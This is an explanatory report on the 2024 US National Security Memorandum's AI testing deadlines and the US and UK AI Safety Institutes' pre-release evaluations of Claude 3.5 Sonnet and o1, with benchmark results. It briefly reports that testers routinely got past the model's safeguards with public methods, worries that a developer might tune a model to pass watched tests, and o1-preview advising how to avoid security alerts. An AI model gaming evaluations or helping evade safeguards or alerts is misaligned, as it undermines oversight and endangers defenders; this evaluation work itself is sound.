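# Were the AI model testing deadlines in the 2024 US National Security Memorandum met?

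## What the memorandum ordered and when each task fell due

President Joe Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. The memorandum covers many subjects, from visas for engineers to software purchases for intelligence agencies. Section 3.3 addresses the risk that an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone break into computer networks or build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. It set deadlines for named agencies to test models before companies released them, build facilities for secret tests, write guidance for developers and report what they found.

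Biden left office on 20 January 2025, 88 days after he signed NSM-25, and its tasks passed to Donald Trump's administration. The memorandum stayed formally in force until 5 June 2026, when Trump rescinded it through *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026).

### What a national security memorandum is

A national security memorandum is an instruction from the President to the executive branch, and Congress does not vote on it. Presidents have used such directives since the Second World War, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019), and have kept many of them secret for years or decades. The name changes with the administration. George W. Bush issued National Security Presidential Directives and Barack Obama Presidential Policy Directives. Biden chose "National Security Memoranda" in February 2021, according to the Federation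 of American Scientists' *Biden Aims for "Highest Standards of Transparency"*. He published the main text of the 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, and kept an annex classified.

The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) advises that a directive has the same legal effect as an executive order. Unless its own text provides otherwise, it stays in effect after a change of administration until a president acts again. NSM-25 has no expiry date, so it did not lapse when the president who issued it left office.

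NSM-25's formal force was a weak guarantee that agencies would meet its deadlines. Under section 8, the memorandum creates no right that anyone could enforce against an agency in court, so only the White House could hold an agency to its dates. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, a legal analysis from the week of the handover, pointed out that Trump could also informally tell agency heads to stop or change the work before he issued any formal document. Such an instruction might leave no public trace.

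### Where the testing tasks came from

NSM-25 originated in Executive Order 14110, Biden's broad order on AI of 30 October 2023. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, counted more than 100 actions in the order for over 50 federal entities. One was to write a memorandum. Section 4.8 gave the National Security Advisor and the Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy 270 days to oversee the drafting and submit a proposal to the President (Federal Register, 2023), which made the proposal due on 26 July 2024. Biden signed the memorandum about three months later, but this is not evidence of a missed deadline because the 270 days applied to the proposal.

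Section 4.8 of the order concerns the government's own use of AI in defence and intelligence, and the use of AI by adversaries. It does not request tests of commercial models. The memorandum's testing tasks come from other sections of the order. Section 4.1 told the Commerce Department to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour, and the Energy Department to plan tools for judging whether a model's output could amount to a nuclear, biological or chemical threat. Section 4.4 gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to study how AI might help people make such weapons. Section 3.3 of the memorandum took up this work and assigned each part to a particular office.

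Section 4.2 of the executive order also required developers of the largest models, by default those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report the results of their own red-team tests to the government. NSM-25 binds only agencies. Shaw counted more than 80 compulsory assignments to agencies in it. He found no mandatory obligation on private companies in its safety provisions, and thought that Trump might leave most of those provisions alone for that reason. Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, but the voluntary scheme in NSM-25 remained.

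### The AI Safety Institute and its access to unreleased models

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) had the most work under section 3.3. It had opened only about a year earlier, in November 2023, according to ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024). It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, and its job was to develop tests and guidelines for advanced AI. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, quotes a senior Biden official describing NSM-25 as the institute's "formal charter". The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), a fact sheet issued with the memorandum, presents the institute as the AI industry's main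 point of contact in the government.

US AISI had secured access to unreleased models eight weeks before Biden signed the National Security Memorandum. NIST's release of 29 August 2024, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, announced memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Each established a framework for US AISI to receive the company's major new models before and after their public release. The parties would work together on how to measure capabilities and risks and how to reduce the risks. US AISI also planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with the British government's AI Safety Institute (UK AISI). Both companies had joined US AISI's consortium that February and had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023, according to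 SC Magazine's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*.

These agreements make the best-known target in section 3.3, tests of at least two models within 180 days, look modest. US AISI already had arrangements with two leading developers, so testing one new model from each would meet the target. FedScoop, which covers government technology, noted the connection at the time in *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. 'squandering' its lead*. The institute still needed the companies to cooperate voluntarily and to have something new to release in that period.

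### Who was to test what

Section 3.3 divides the work by classification and by subject. US AISI was to lead voluntary unclassified testing of frontier models, which NSM-25 defines as general-purpose AI systems near the cutting edge of performance. Its remit covered cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and system autonomy, meaning what a model can do without a person directing it. The Energy Department had the lead on nuclear risk.

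Other agencies were to run the classified tests. The National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence and codebreaking service, took cyber through its AI Security Center. Its tests had to gauge how far a model, if misused, could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department was to act mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that looks after nuclear weapons. In the White House text its job is the most detailed of all:

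- facilities for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that use secret weapons information;
- automated evaluations, with regular updates;
- an interface for human red-teamers;
- legal and technical arrangements for moving government, openly available and proprietary models into those facilities quickly.

The memorandum divided responsibility for classified chemical and biological testing among several agencies. The Department of Homeland Security, the Energy Department and US AISI were to write a roadmap for classified evaluations together, in consultation with the Defense Department. Homeland Security would supply threat information and help interpret results, and the Energy Department would provide facilities through a pilot project. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) instead assigns responsibility for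 chemical and biological threats to Homeland Security, in coordination with other agencies.

None of this touched the tests that an agency runs on a product before buying it. Section 3.3(d) left those with the agency concerned.

### The dated tasks

Thirteen tasks in section 3.3 have deadlines counted in days from 24 October 2024. The table lists them by due date, with the memorandum's operative words in quotation marks.

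| Due date | Day | Agency | Task | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | 120 | NSA, through its AI Security Center | "shall develop the capability" for rapid classified testing of models' offensive cyber abilities | 3.3(f)(ii) |
| 21 February 2025 | 120 | Energy Department, mainly NNSA | "shall seek to develop the capability" for rapid testing of nuclear and radiological risks | 3.3(f)(iii) |
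| 22 April 2025 | 180 | US AISI | "shall pursue voluntary preliminary testing of at least two frontier AI models" before release, "subject to private sector cooperation" | 3.3(e)(i) |
| 22 April 2025 | 180 | US AISI | "shall issue guidance for AI developers" on testing and managing the risks of dual-use foundation models | 3.3(e)(ii) |
| 22 April 2025 | 180 | US AISI | "shall develop or recommend benchmarks or other methods" for assessing science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning | 3.3(e)(iii) |
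| 22 April 2025 | 180 | Energy Department | shall use its new capability "to complete initial evaluations" of a frontier model for nuclear and radiological risk, within 30 days of NNSA getting access | 3.3(f)(iii)(A) |
| 22 April 2025 | 180 | National Science Foundation, with other agencies | "shall seek to convene" research institutions and publishers on voluntary standards for publishing computational biology and chemistry | 3.3(g)(iv) |
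| 22 May 2025 | 210 | Energy Department, Homeland Security and US AISI | "shall coordinate to develop a roadmap" for classified chemical and biological evaluations | 3.3(g)(i)(A) |
| 21 June 2025 | 240 | Defense, Health and Human Services, Energy, Homeland Security, National Science Foundation and others | "shall, as appropriate, support efforts" to use computing and AI for biosafety and biosecurity | 3.3(g)(ii) |
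| 21 July 2025 | 270 | US AISI | "shall submit" at least one report to the President on its safety assessments, then at least one a year | 3.3(e)(v) |
| 21 July 2025 | 270 | Energy Department | "shall submit" at least one assessment to the President on its nuclear evaluations, then at least one a year | 3.3(f)(iii)(B) |
| 21 July 2025 | 270 | Energy Department | "shall establish a pilot project" with facilities for classified chemical and biological tests | 3.3(g)(i)(C) |
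| 17 April 2026 | 540 | White House science office, National Security Council staff and pandemic preparedness office | "shall develop guidance" on the benefits and risks of biological and chemical research done by computer | 3.3(g)(v) |

The term "dual-use foundation model" in the guidance task comes from Executive Order 14110 and means a large general-purpose model that could pose serious security risks.

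Only two of the thirteen tasks, US AISI's testing of two models and the Energy Department's initial nuclear evaluation, required anyone to test a model by a set date. The NSA had to be able to test by day 120, but the memorandum set no date for an actual cyber test. On the chemical and biological side, the tasks with deadlines were a roadmap and a pilot project. Three further tasks (the meeting of publishers, the biosecurity computing work and the guidance due in 2026) concern the conduct of research and relate only indirectly to model testing.

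Some tasks come with a specification. The two-model tests had to assess whether a model could:

- aid offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously;
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such abilities.

US AISI could add other risks to the list. It had to share its findings with the National Security Advisor and the developer, along with any measures the developer might take before release. The guidance for developers had to explain how to measure dangerous capabilities, prevent misuse and check that safeguards work. It also had to cover harms such as using models to harass or impersonate people, and how to manage risk from early planning through to release. US AISI's report to the President had to summarise its findings, say whether it had judged any fixes necessary and whether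 they had worked, and assess the testing methods.

### Duties without a date

Section 3.3 contains other duties that have no place on the calendar, either because they are continuous or because some later event sets them off:

- US AISI was to serve as the main government contact for AI developers and to build a lasting capability for voluntary unclassified testing. The agencies with classified roles were to build lasting capabilities of their own.
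- If US AISI or another agency found that a dual-use foundation model could significantly harm public safety, US AISI was to tell the developer.
- Every agency that ran or funded safety tests of AI systems was to send the results to US AISI within 30 days of completing them, subject to the rules on secret information.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, was to go on applying US AISI's guidance to critical infrastructure.
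- The government as a whole was to advance classified chemical and biological evaluations, with continuing technical support from Homeland Security.
- Once US AISI had published its chemical and biological safety guidance, agencies that release their own models trained largely on such data were to follow it where feasible.
- Eight departments and agencies were to give priority to research on AI safety and security, and several were to publish unclassified guidance on known weaknesses of AI systems where appropriate.
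- The Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies were to consider how AI analysis might expose secrets in redacted or anonymised documents.

### Day 88

Biden signed NSM-25 twelve days before the presidential election, and Trump took office 88 days after the signing. The earliest deadlines in section 3.3 fell on day 120, a month into Trump's term, and the two-model task was due on day 180, three months into it. No dated testing task was therefore due while Biden was President. Any of this work that agencies had finished by 20 January 2025, including the two joint tests that US AISI published with UK AISI, was early.

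The memorandum allowed more time for testing than for a few other tasks, which were due before Biden left office. The Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI, and agencies' chief AI officers had 45 days to form a coordination group.

All thirteen deadlines in the table fell while Trump was president and NSM-25 was still formally in force. The last came 49 days before he rescinded it. The yearly reports fell due only once, because a second round, counted from the first deadline, would have been due on 21 July 2026, more than six weeks after the rescission.

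### What counts as meeting a task

How much an agency had to show depends on the verb in the table. US AISI had to "pursue" tests, subject to the cooperation of private companies. It could have claimed compliance without testing anything if it had asked in good time and every developer had refused. The Energy Department had to "seek to develop" a nuclear testing capability, while the NSA had to develop one for cyber. The department's evaluation task is firmly worded, but it depends on the capability that the department only had to seek to develop. Its 30-day deadline also runs from when NNSA gets access to a model at a suitable level of classification, so there is no deadline without that access.

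Section 8 makes the whole memorandum subject to the availability of appropriations. On the day of its release, Jake Sullivan, Biden's National Security Advisor, gave a speech asking Congress to fund the memorandum's requirements, FedScoop reported.

It makes sense to judge each task by whether the test, document or facility it describes came into existence, and then to note where the wording would excuse its absence. Reading the wording so generously that hardly any agency could fail would be impractical, because outsiders can see a published test but not a request that a company turned down. Some cases are still arguable, such as whether a public draft counts as issued guidance.

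Much of the evidence was never meant to be public. The yearly reports on testing were to go to the President through the National Security Advisor. Section 6 of the White House text also required the Commerce, Energy and Defense Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and others to each give the President a detailed account by day 270 of what they had done on each of their tasks, with the National Security Agency's account attached as an appendix. Those accounts, if the agencies wrote them, would settle most questions about section 3.3, but NSM-25 does not require agencies to publish them.

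Four labels describe the outcome of each task. "Done before the transition" means that the agency had completed the task by 20 January 2025. "Done later" means that it did so after that date, whether or not it met the deadline. "Drafted only" means that the agency released a draft but no final version. "No public record" means that nothing public shows the task was completed, though an agency may have done it in secret. A classified cyber test would probably get this last label even if the NSA did everything Biden asked. The label is much stronger evidence that a task was not completed when the task was meant to produce a public document, such as the guidance for developers.

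## The joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

US AISI and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave Anthropic their findings before the company released the model on 22 October 2024. Biden signed NSM-25 two days later. The institutes published their results on 19 November in a summary, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and in a technical report of nearly 50 pages. They therefore finished the testing before the memorandum set the two-model task and published the results afterwards, which is relevant to whether the test counts towards that task.

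The joint test clearly took place before the model's release, because Anthropic mentioned it in both the launch announcement and the *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. One line of the technical report mistakenly dates the release to 10 October, but the report's introduction and the model's version number both give 22 October.

### Access to the model

The institutes say they tested the model during a "limited period" of access, but they don't give the number of days. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes how the British institute, UK AISI, got access to companies' models. In 2023 the British government asked AI companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies refused, and the government dropped the request. UK AISI instead connected to models running on the companies' own computers.

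Some researchers worried that a company that could watch the tests might adjust its model to pass them, so the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests or require individual testers to identify themselves. The testers kept classified information out of their questions and used harmless stand-ins. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice on experiments with a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one. TIME reported that UK AISI tested the upgraded Claude this way.

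US AISI also had a "helpful-only" version of the new model, which does not refuse requests and which Anthropic has not released to the public. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI describe using it to grade answers on harmful subjects, which an ordinary model might refuse to do. They do not report any tests of the helpful-only version's own capabilities.

*US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024), by the regulatory news service MLex, put "joint" in quotation marks and described the testing as parallel. This is a fair description, since each institute ran its own tests, although the two cooperated on methods and on interpreting the findings. The tests covered four domains: biology, cyber, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards against misuse.

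For comparison, they tested three reference models that were already publicly available: the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. Only US AISI's biology and cyber tests included o1-preview. In the other capability tests, "the best reference model" means the better of the original Sonnet and GPT-4o.

### Methods common to both joint tests

The institutes used three methods in this test and again in December 2024, when they tested OpenAI's o1. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the methods in the same terms. The institutes also red-teamed the safeguards in the Claude test, but not in the o1 test.

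In question answering, the model answers a fixed set of questions on a subject. Another model usually grades the answers, and a person who knows the correct answers checks the grading.

Agent tasks are more elaborate because the model has to do something, not just describe it. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of available tools and a record of everything it has done so far. The model writes out its reasoning and proposes an action. The software runs the action in an isolated virtual computer, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. This loop repeats until the model finishes the task or reaches a step limit. The tools include a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. For cyber tasks, the testers added Ghidra, the NSA's program for taking software apart to see how it works.

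In expert probing, a specialist works with the model to study what it can and cannot do. In UK AISI's cyber tests of Claude, specialists gave the model hints, or edited its output when it went off course, to find the least help it needed to complete a task it had failed alone.

Before the scored runs, staff tried the tests on a separate development set of tasks and fixed prompts or tools that were limiting the model's performance. In the Claude test, they tuned the agent software mainly for the two Claude models. This makes the tests less likely to miss a dangerous improvement, but a small lead for Claude over an OpenAI model may come from the software.

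### Cyber results

The table gives the main scores. The percentages are not comparable from row to row, because the institutes counted attempts differently in different tests.

| Test | Institute | Size | Upgraded Claude | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public cyber challenges | US AISI | 40 challenges | 32.5% | 35% (June Claude and o1-preview) |
| Cyber, technical non-expert level | UK AISI | 29 challenges | 90% | 82% (June Claude) |
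| Cyber, apprentice level | UK AISI | 14 challenges | 36% | 29% (June Claude) |
| Improving machine-learning models | US AISI | 9 tasks | 57% | 48% (June Claude) |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 6 groups of tasks | 66% | 64% (June Claude) |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 6 groups of tasks | 47% | 35% (GPT-4o) |

US AISI's cyber test used Cybench, a public collection of challenges from four professional hacking competitions. In each challenge, the agent has to find and exploit a weakness to recover a hidden string of text, called the "flag". Every model had ten attempts at each challenge, and an attempt failed if the model did not submit the flag within 100 messages. A challenge counted as solved if at least one attempt succeeded, a measure the institutes call Pass@10. They chose it because an attacker can often check whether an attempt has worked and try again.

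The upgraded Claude solved 13 of the 40 challenges (32.5%), while the June Claude and o1-preview each solved 14 (35%). Those two models each solved the same 13 as the upgraded Claude plus one more, which each solved in only one of ten attempts. A model with a one-in-ten chance on every attempt will fail all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), so luck could easily explain the difference.

Averaging over all attempts reverses the order. On that measure, the upgraded Claude scored 26.5%, o1-preview 25.8% and the June Claude 25.3%. The institutes calculate the standard error of each average as s/√N, where s is the standard deviation of the task scores and N is the number of tasks. For the upgraded Claude, the standard error is 6.6 percentage points. Most of this error reflects how much the score might change with a different set of challenges. Since every model faced the same 40 challenges,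 it is only a rough guide to how uncertain the gap between two models is.

Better evidence came a month later, when US AISI and UK AISI (2024) made some changes to the set-up and ran the two Claude models through Cybench again for comparison with o1. The upgraded Claude solved 35% of the tasks and the June Claude 32.5%.

UK AISI used 47 challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 written privately, and had experts rate their difficulty. It also counted a challenge as solved after one success in ten attempts. "Apprentice" level means the skills of someone with one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. Only 14 challenges had that rating, so the scores of 36% and 29% represent five and four solved challenges. In the retest for the o1 report, the same model scored 46% on 13 challenges.

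The easier level has 29 challenges for people with technical training but little knowledge of security. The upgraded Claude solved 90% of them and GPT-4o solved 52%. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the agent software favoured Claude. Every model failed three challenges rated at "practitioner" level or above, meaning the skills of someone with at least three years in the profession.

The expert probing gives a better idea of where the model's abilities stopped. One difficult challenge required the agent to exploit three weaknesses. Claude consistently found two of them but could not complete the core of the task, even with hints. On an apprentice-level challenge, it failed to produce a working attack even after the specialists gave it the right strategy and partly written code. On another, it found all the devices on a network and drew up a correct plan but could not carry it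 out. In these cases the model could often identify what needed doing, but an attacker would still have had to do the harder part.

### Software and AI development results

These tests measured whether a model could help build or improve other AI systems. US AISI used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public collection of tasks in which an agent has to make a machine-learning model more accurate or faster. One task is to train a classifier that recognises marine wildlife in underwater photographs. A score of 0% equals the performance of the starting code or a simple baseline, and 100% equals the best human score on a public leaderboard, or the highest possible score where there is no leaderboard.

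Each model had five attempts at each task, and US AISI averaged the scores. The upgraded Claude scored 57%. The published summary gives 48% for the best reference model, while the detailed results give 46%. US AISI found no statistically significant improvement over the June Claude on either figure. The upgraded model had the highest average on six of the nine tasks, but it scored 10% on speeding up a language model, compared with 47% for the June version. Its overall score fell to 49% in the retest for the o1 report, even though it had ten attempts at each task and a higher limit on messages.

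UK AISI used 14 groups of tasks, just over half of them adapted from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. The headline figures are averages over single attempts, so repeated tries do not inflate them. They also weight every group equally regardless of size, which affects the general reasoning result, where the upgraded Claude scored 47% and GPT-4o 35%. About eight points of that 12-point gap come from one group of four short tasks on working out whether a business activity makes a profit. Claude succeeded in 87% of attempts at these tasks and GPT-4o in 37%.

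The two-point lead in software engineering also comes from mixed results. The upgraded Claude did much better than the June version at debugging small libraries (95% against 60%) and much worse at building an imitation of a commercial AI service (20% against 50%). On the hardest machine-learning tasks, it succeeded 5% of the time on average, while the reference models never succeeded.

TIME wrote that the upgraded Sonnet did better in the joint tests than any other model the institutes had tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research. It did score highest, but its lead over the June version was within the margin of error in US AISI's test and two points in UK AISI's software test.

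### Biology and safeguards

The published biology findings come from US AISI alone. It used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, and compared the models with PhD-level experts. It chose five of the eight question sets, with a total of 1,166 questions. They cover DNA and protein sequences, the steps for cloning (copying and combining DNA), laboratory protocols, and figures and tables from research papers.

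Without extra tools, the upgraded Claude scored well below the experts on everything except the tables, where it was about level with them. US AISI then gave the models a Python interpreter loaded with bioinformatics software for the sequence and cloning questions, because the experts had also been able to use tools for those. The upgraded Claude's score on sequences rose to slightly above the experts', but its score on cloning did not clearly change and stayed well below theirs.

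The model matched or beat specialists on two kinds of multiple-choice question. US AISI cautioned that a model can get such questions right by eliminating wrong answers, and that once scores reach expert level, testers need other methods as well to judge how much a model helps in practice. It suggested that studies of people doing real laboratory work could show this better. US AISI did not test the model's knowledge of biological weapons.

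UK AISI withheld its biology findings "at this time", and the technical report gives no reason. TIME reported that the institute often keeps results private, citing security and intellectual property.

Both institutes found that they could routinely get round the versions of the safeguards they tested, often with publicly known methods. This finding matched earlier research on other AI systems.

### Caveats and criticism

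US AISI and UK AISI called their findings preliminary and warned against treating them as evidence that the model was, or was not, safe to release. They expected users to find ways to get better performance from the model than testers had in a limited time. They had also spent far less on each task than a human worker would have cost, so a user with a bigger budget might get better results.

Some test questions are public, so the model may have seen the answers in training. UK AISI checked its cyber challenges for this and found slightly lower scores on the private ones. That could mean the model had seen answers to the public ones, but the numbers were too small to tell. In UK AISI's software tests, some tasks had fewer attempts than planned, and some technical faults may have counted as failures by the model.

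The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, found the results alarming. It said the model's ability to match experts on the sequence questions and its weak safeguards were a terrible combination. It argued that in any other industry, a key product that failed key safety tests would be recalled and future versions would face long delays. It wanted Congress to formally authorise US AISI.

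Neither institute seems to have replied to this in public. One weakness of the recall comparison is that it depends on a pass mark, which the joint test did not have. The institutes measured what the model could do and how well its safeguards held up, and left the decision about release to Anthropic. Anthropic had made its own assessment of catastrophic risks, and said in its launch announcement that the ASL-2 Standard, a level of precautions in its safety policy, remained appropriate. The group's argument is stronger if it is about the arrangement as a whole, because Anthropic had the findings before release, yet the institutes' technical report does not record whether the company changed anything in response.

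TIME similarly wrote that UK AISI had not yet proved that its testing in general made AI systems safer, and that the institute often did not disclose whether companies had acted on its findings. Irving agreed that such tests cannot certify a model as safe. He told the magazine that the science was not strong enough to rule out every risk, and that some of the necessary experiments could only happen inside the companies.

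The depth of testers' access had drawn criticism before this test. A forum post about the June model, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred that UK AISI had received only very shallow access to it, and argued that testers with so little access may miss dangerous abilities that users later bring out. US AISI had a helpful-only version, which suggests that access had improved somewhat by October, at least for grading.

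The testing still depended on Anthropic's consent. Irving told TIME that in a purely voluntary system it was hard to avoid needing good relations with the developers. Nearly two years after the joint test, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

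## The joint test of OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, six weeks after Biden signed NSM-25. Before the release, US AISI and UK AISI tested a version of the model and shared their findings with OpenAI. They published a summary and a technical report on 18 December, 33 days before the transition.

OpenAI trained o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. An earlier version, o1-preview, came out in September 2024 and was one of the reference models in the Claude test.

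### When the testing took place

The institutes finished testing Claude before Biden signed the memorandum on 24 October. It is less clear whether they started testing o1 before then, because US AISI and UK AISI again mention only a "limited period" of access and give no start date. In its system card for o1, which describes the tests done on the model, OpenAI (2024) confirms that both institutes tested "a version" of it before release, but doesn't date their work or include their results. OpenAI does say that its outside red-teamers had access to successive snapshots of o1 from October to early December. If the institutes had a similar schedule, they could have started before or after 24 October.

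The institutes compared o1 with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which their technical report identifies by its name on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models. This suggests that they used the public version, released on 22 October, and so ran the comparison after that date. Most of the work therefore probably took place after Biden signed NSM-25, though nothing published proves it.

### An early version that struggled with tools

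The early version of o1 had problems calling tools and formatting its output. In agent tasks, an action that the testers' software can't read does nothing, so a model can fail a task for reasons that have little to do with the skill being tested.

US AISI and UK AISI adjusted their prompts and added simple mechanisms to help the agent recover from errors. They ran the full set of tests, found remaining problems, went back to the development tasks to reduce them, and reran the full set. They had done only one full run in the Claude test.

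METR had similar trouble with an early version of o1, according to OpenAI. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. With METR's basic agent software, o1 seemed to do worse than a public model. After METR adapted the software, partly by having it choose among six options at each step, o1 scored higher than the best public model had with the basic software. METR and the institutes may have tested different versions of o1, but METR's experience shows how much the agent software could affect o1's scores.

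The tested version also lacked some of the safety measures that OpenAI planned for the public release. The released model could therefore have done better than the tested one by handling tools better, or worse on harmful tasks by refusing them. The institutes made no claims about other versions of o1.

Some evidence suggests that the released model was stronger relative to its rivals than the joint test indicated. Epoch AI's *o1*, a page in a research group's database of models, gives o1 141 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, against 133 for the upgraded Claude, and ranked it first of the 86 models tracked at the time. NIST described the tested version as largely on par with the reference models, apart from extra ability in cryptography. The two findings are not directly comparable, because o1 had a particularly large lead in mathematics, which the joint test did not cover.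 Epoch AI also dates the version it tracks to 17 December, twelve days after the launch.

### Differences from the Claude test

The o1 test covered three domains: cyber, biology, and software and AI development. The institutes reported no tests of safeguards and gave no reason, but tests of an early version's incomplete safeguards would have revealed little about the released model's. UK AISI's experiments with hints do not appear in the o1 report either. UK AISI said that manual probing would have been more informative with more time, and that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities.

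Four other government bodies helped US AISI this time. NIST credits experts from the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with helping with the cyber tests, and experts from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security with helping with biology. In its summary of the Claude test, NIST mentions only the two institutes' own staff.

The NSA and CISA experts and specialists from US AISI read records of what o1 and the reference models did during the challenges. They gave opinions on how difficult and realistic the tasks were and on what the models' strengths and weaknesses might mean for real operations. The institutes did not publish those opinions, and NIST does not say what the biology experts did. The NSA helped review an unclassified test, which is much less than the classified testing that NSM-25 assigned to it. US AISI also chaired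 TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency taskforce formed in November 2024.

### Cyber results

The main scores are below. As in the Claude test, the percentages are not comparable from row to row.

| Test | Institute | Size | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public cyber challenges | US AISI | 40 challenges | 45% | 35% (upgraded Claude and o1-preview) |
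| Cyber, technical non-expert level | UK AISI | not stated | 79% | 90% (upgraded Claude) |
| Cyber, apprentice level | UK AISI | 13 challenges | 36% | 46% (upgraded Claude) |
| Improving machine-learning models | US AISI | 8 tasks with scores | 48% | 49% (upgraded Claude and o1-preview) |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 7 groups of tasks | 50% | 67% (upgraded Claude) |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 8 groups of tasks | 57% | 58% (o1-preview) |
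| Machine learning | UK AISI | 2 groups of tasks | 2% | 2% (upgraded Claude) |

o1's clearest lead was on Cybench, the set of 40 hacking challenges that US AISI had also used for Claude. With ten attempts at each challenge, o1 solved 18 (45%), while the upgraded Claude and o1-preview each solved 14 (35%). The 18 included every challenge that any reference model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. o1 solved one of those three in all ten attempts, another in three attempts and the last in only one. Luck could explain the last of these, but hardly the first.

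The standard error of o1's score is about 8 percentage points (√(0.45 × 0.55 / 39) ≈ 0.08), nearly as large as its ten-point lead. It is better to compare two models only on the challenges where their results differed. o1 solved all four of the challenges where its result differed from the upgraded Claude's. If the two models were equally good, one of them would win all four one time in eight (2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125). This is some evidence that o1 has a real advantage, and its success in every attempt at one of the cryptography challenges strengthens that evidence. Averaged over all attempts, o1's lead was smaller, at 34.5% to 29.8%.

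o1 kept solving challenges late in its allowance of 100 messages, after the other models had mostly levelled off, so a higher limit might have increased its lead. It still had a clear ceiling. Cybench records how long the first human team took to solve each challenge in competition, and no model solved any of the 16 challenges that took more than 75 minutes.

In UK AISI's cyber tests, o1 did slightly worse than the upgraded Claude, solving 79% of the challenges at the technical non-expert level compared with Claude's 90%. If UK AISI used the same 29 challenges as in the Claude test, o1 solved 23 and Claude solved 26.

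The apprentice-level score is uncertain. NIST's summary and the results section of the technical report both give o1 36%, but an earlier passage in the report gives 46%, the same as Claude. Solving six of the 13 challenges would give 46%, but no whole number of challenges gives 36%, since four would give 31% and five would give 38%. UK AISI also gives 36% as o1's score for finding vulnerabilities at this level, and the overall figure may have come from there. The true gap between o1 and Claude is probably no more than one or two challenges, and US AISI and UK AISI describe o1 as within the margin of error of the best reference models at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

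o1 could do some non-expert tasks that involved planning and carrying out an attack, but it completed none at apprentice level or above. UK AISI had few tests of this kind and drew no strong conclusions. Models have since improved greatly: in 2026 UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish, the second model to do so.

UK AISI also reported that o1-preview could warn a user when a technique might set off security alerts and could suggest how to avoid them. UK AISI inferred from o1's automated test scores that o1 could probably do the same.

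### Software and AI development results

o1's 17-point deficit in software engineering partly reflects one group of tasks called Bugged Tools. The agent has to answer questions using tools that may be faulty, and give a correct answer when a tool is wrong. o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts and the upgraded Claude in 72%. UK AISI's list of tasks places this group under general reasoning, but the published averages work out only if it counts as software engineering. Without it, o1's software score would be 54% and Claude's 66%. Counting it under general reasoning would lower o1's score there to 54%, against 59% for o1-preview.

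When UK AISI counted a task as solved if a model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, instead of averaging single attempts, o1 matched the upgraded Claude on five of the seven software groups. For example, both models built an imitation of a commercial AI service at least once, but o1 succeeded in 30% of its attempts and Claude in 60%. Tool problems that made o1 unreliable at tasks it could do would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary inconsistency.

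In general reasoning, o1 scored higher than o1-preview and both Claude models on six of the eight groups. These included all three levels of GAIA, a large set of questions that require browsing the web and combining information. o1's average was just below o1-preview's because it did much worse on the other two groups, which were small but counted as much as the large ones. One was about finding mistakes in other agents' work, and the other was about calculating profits.

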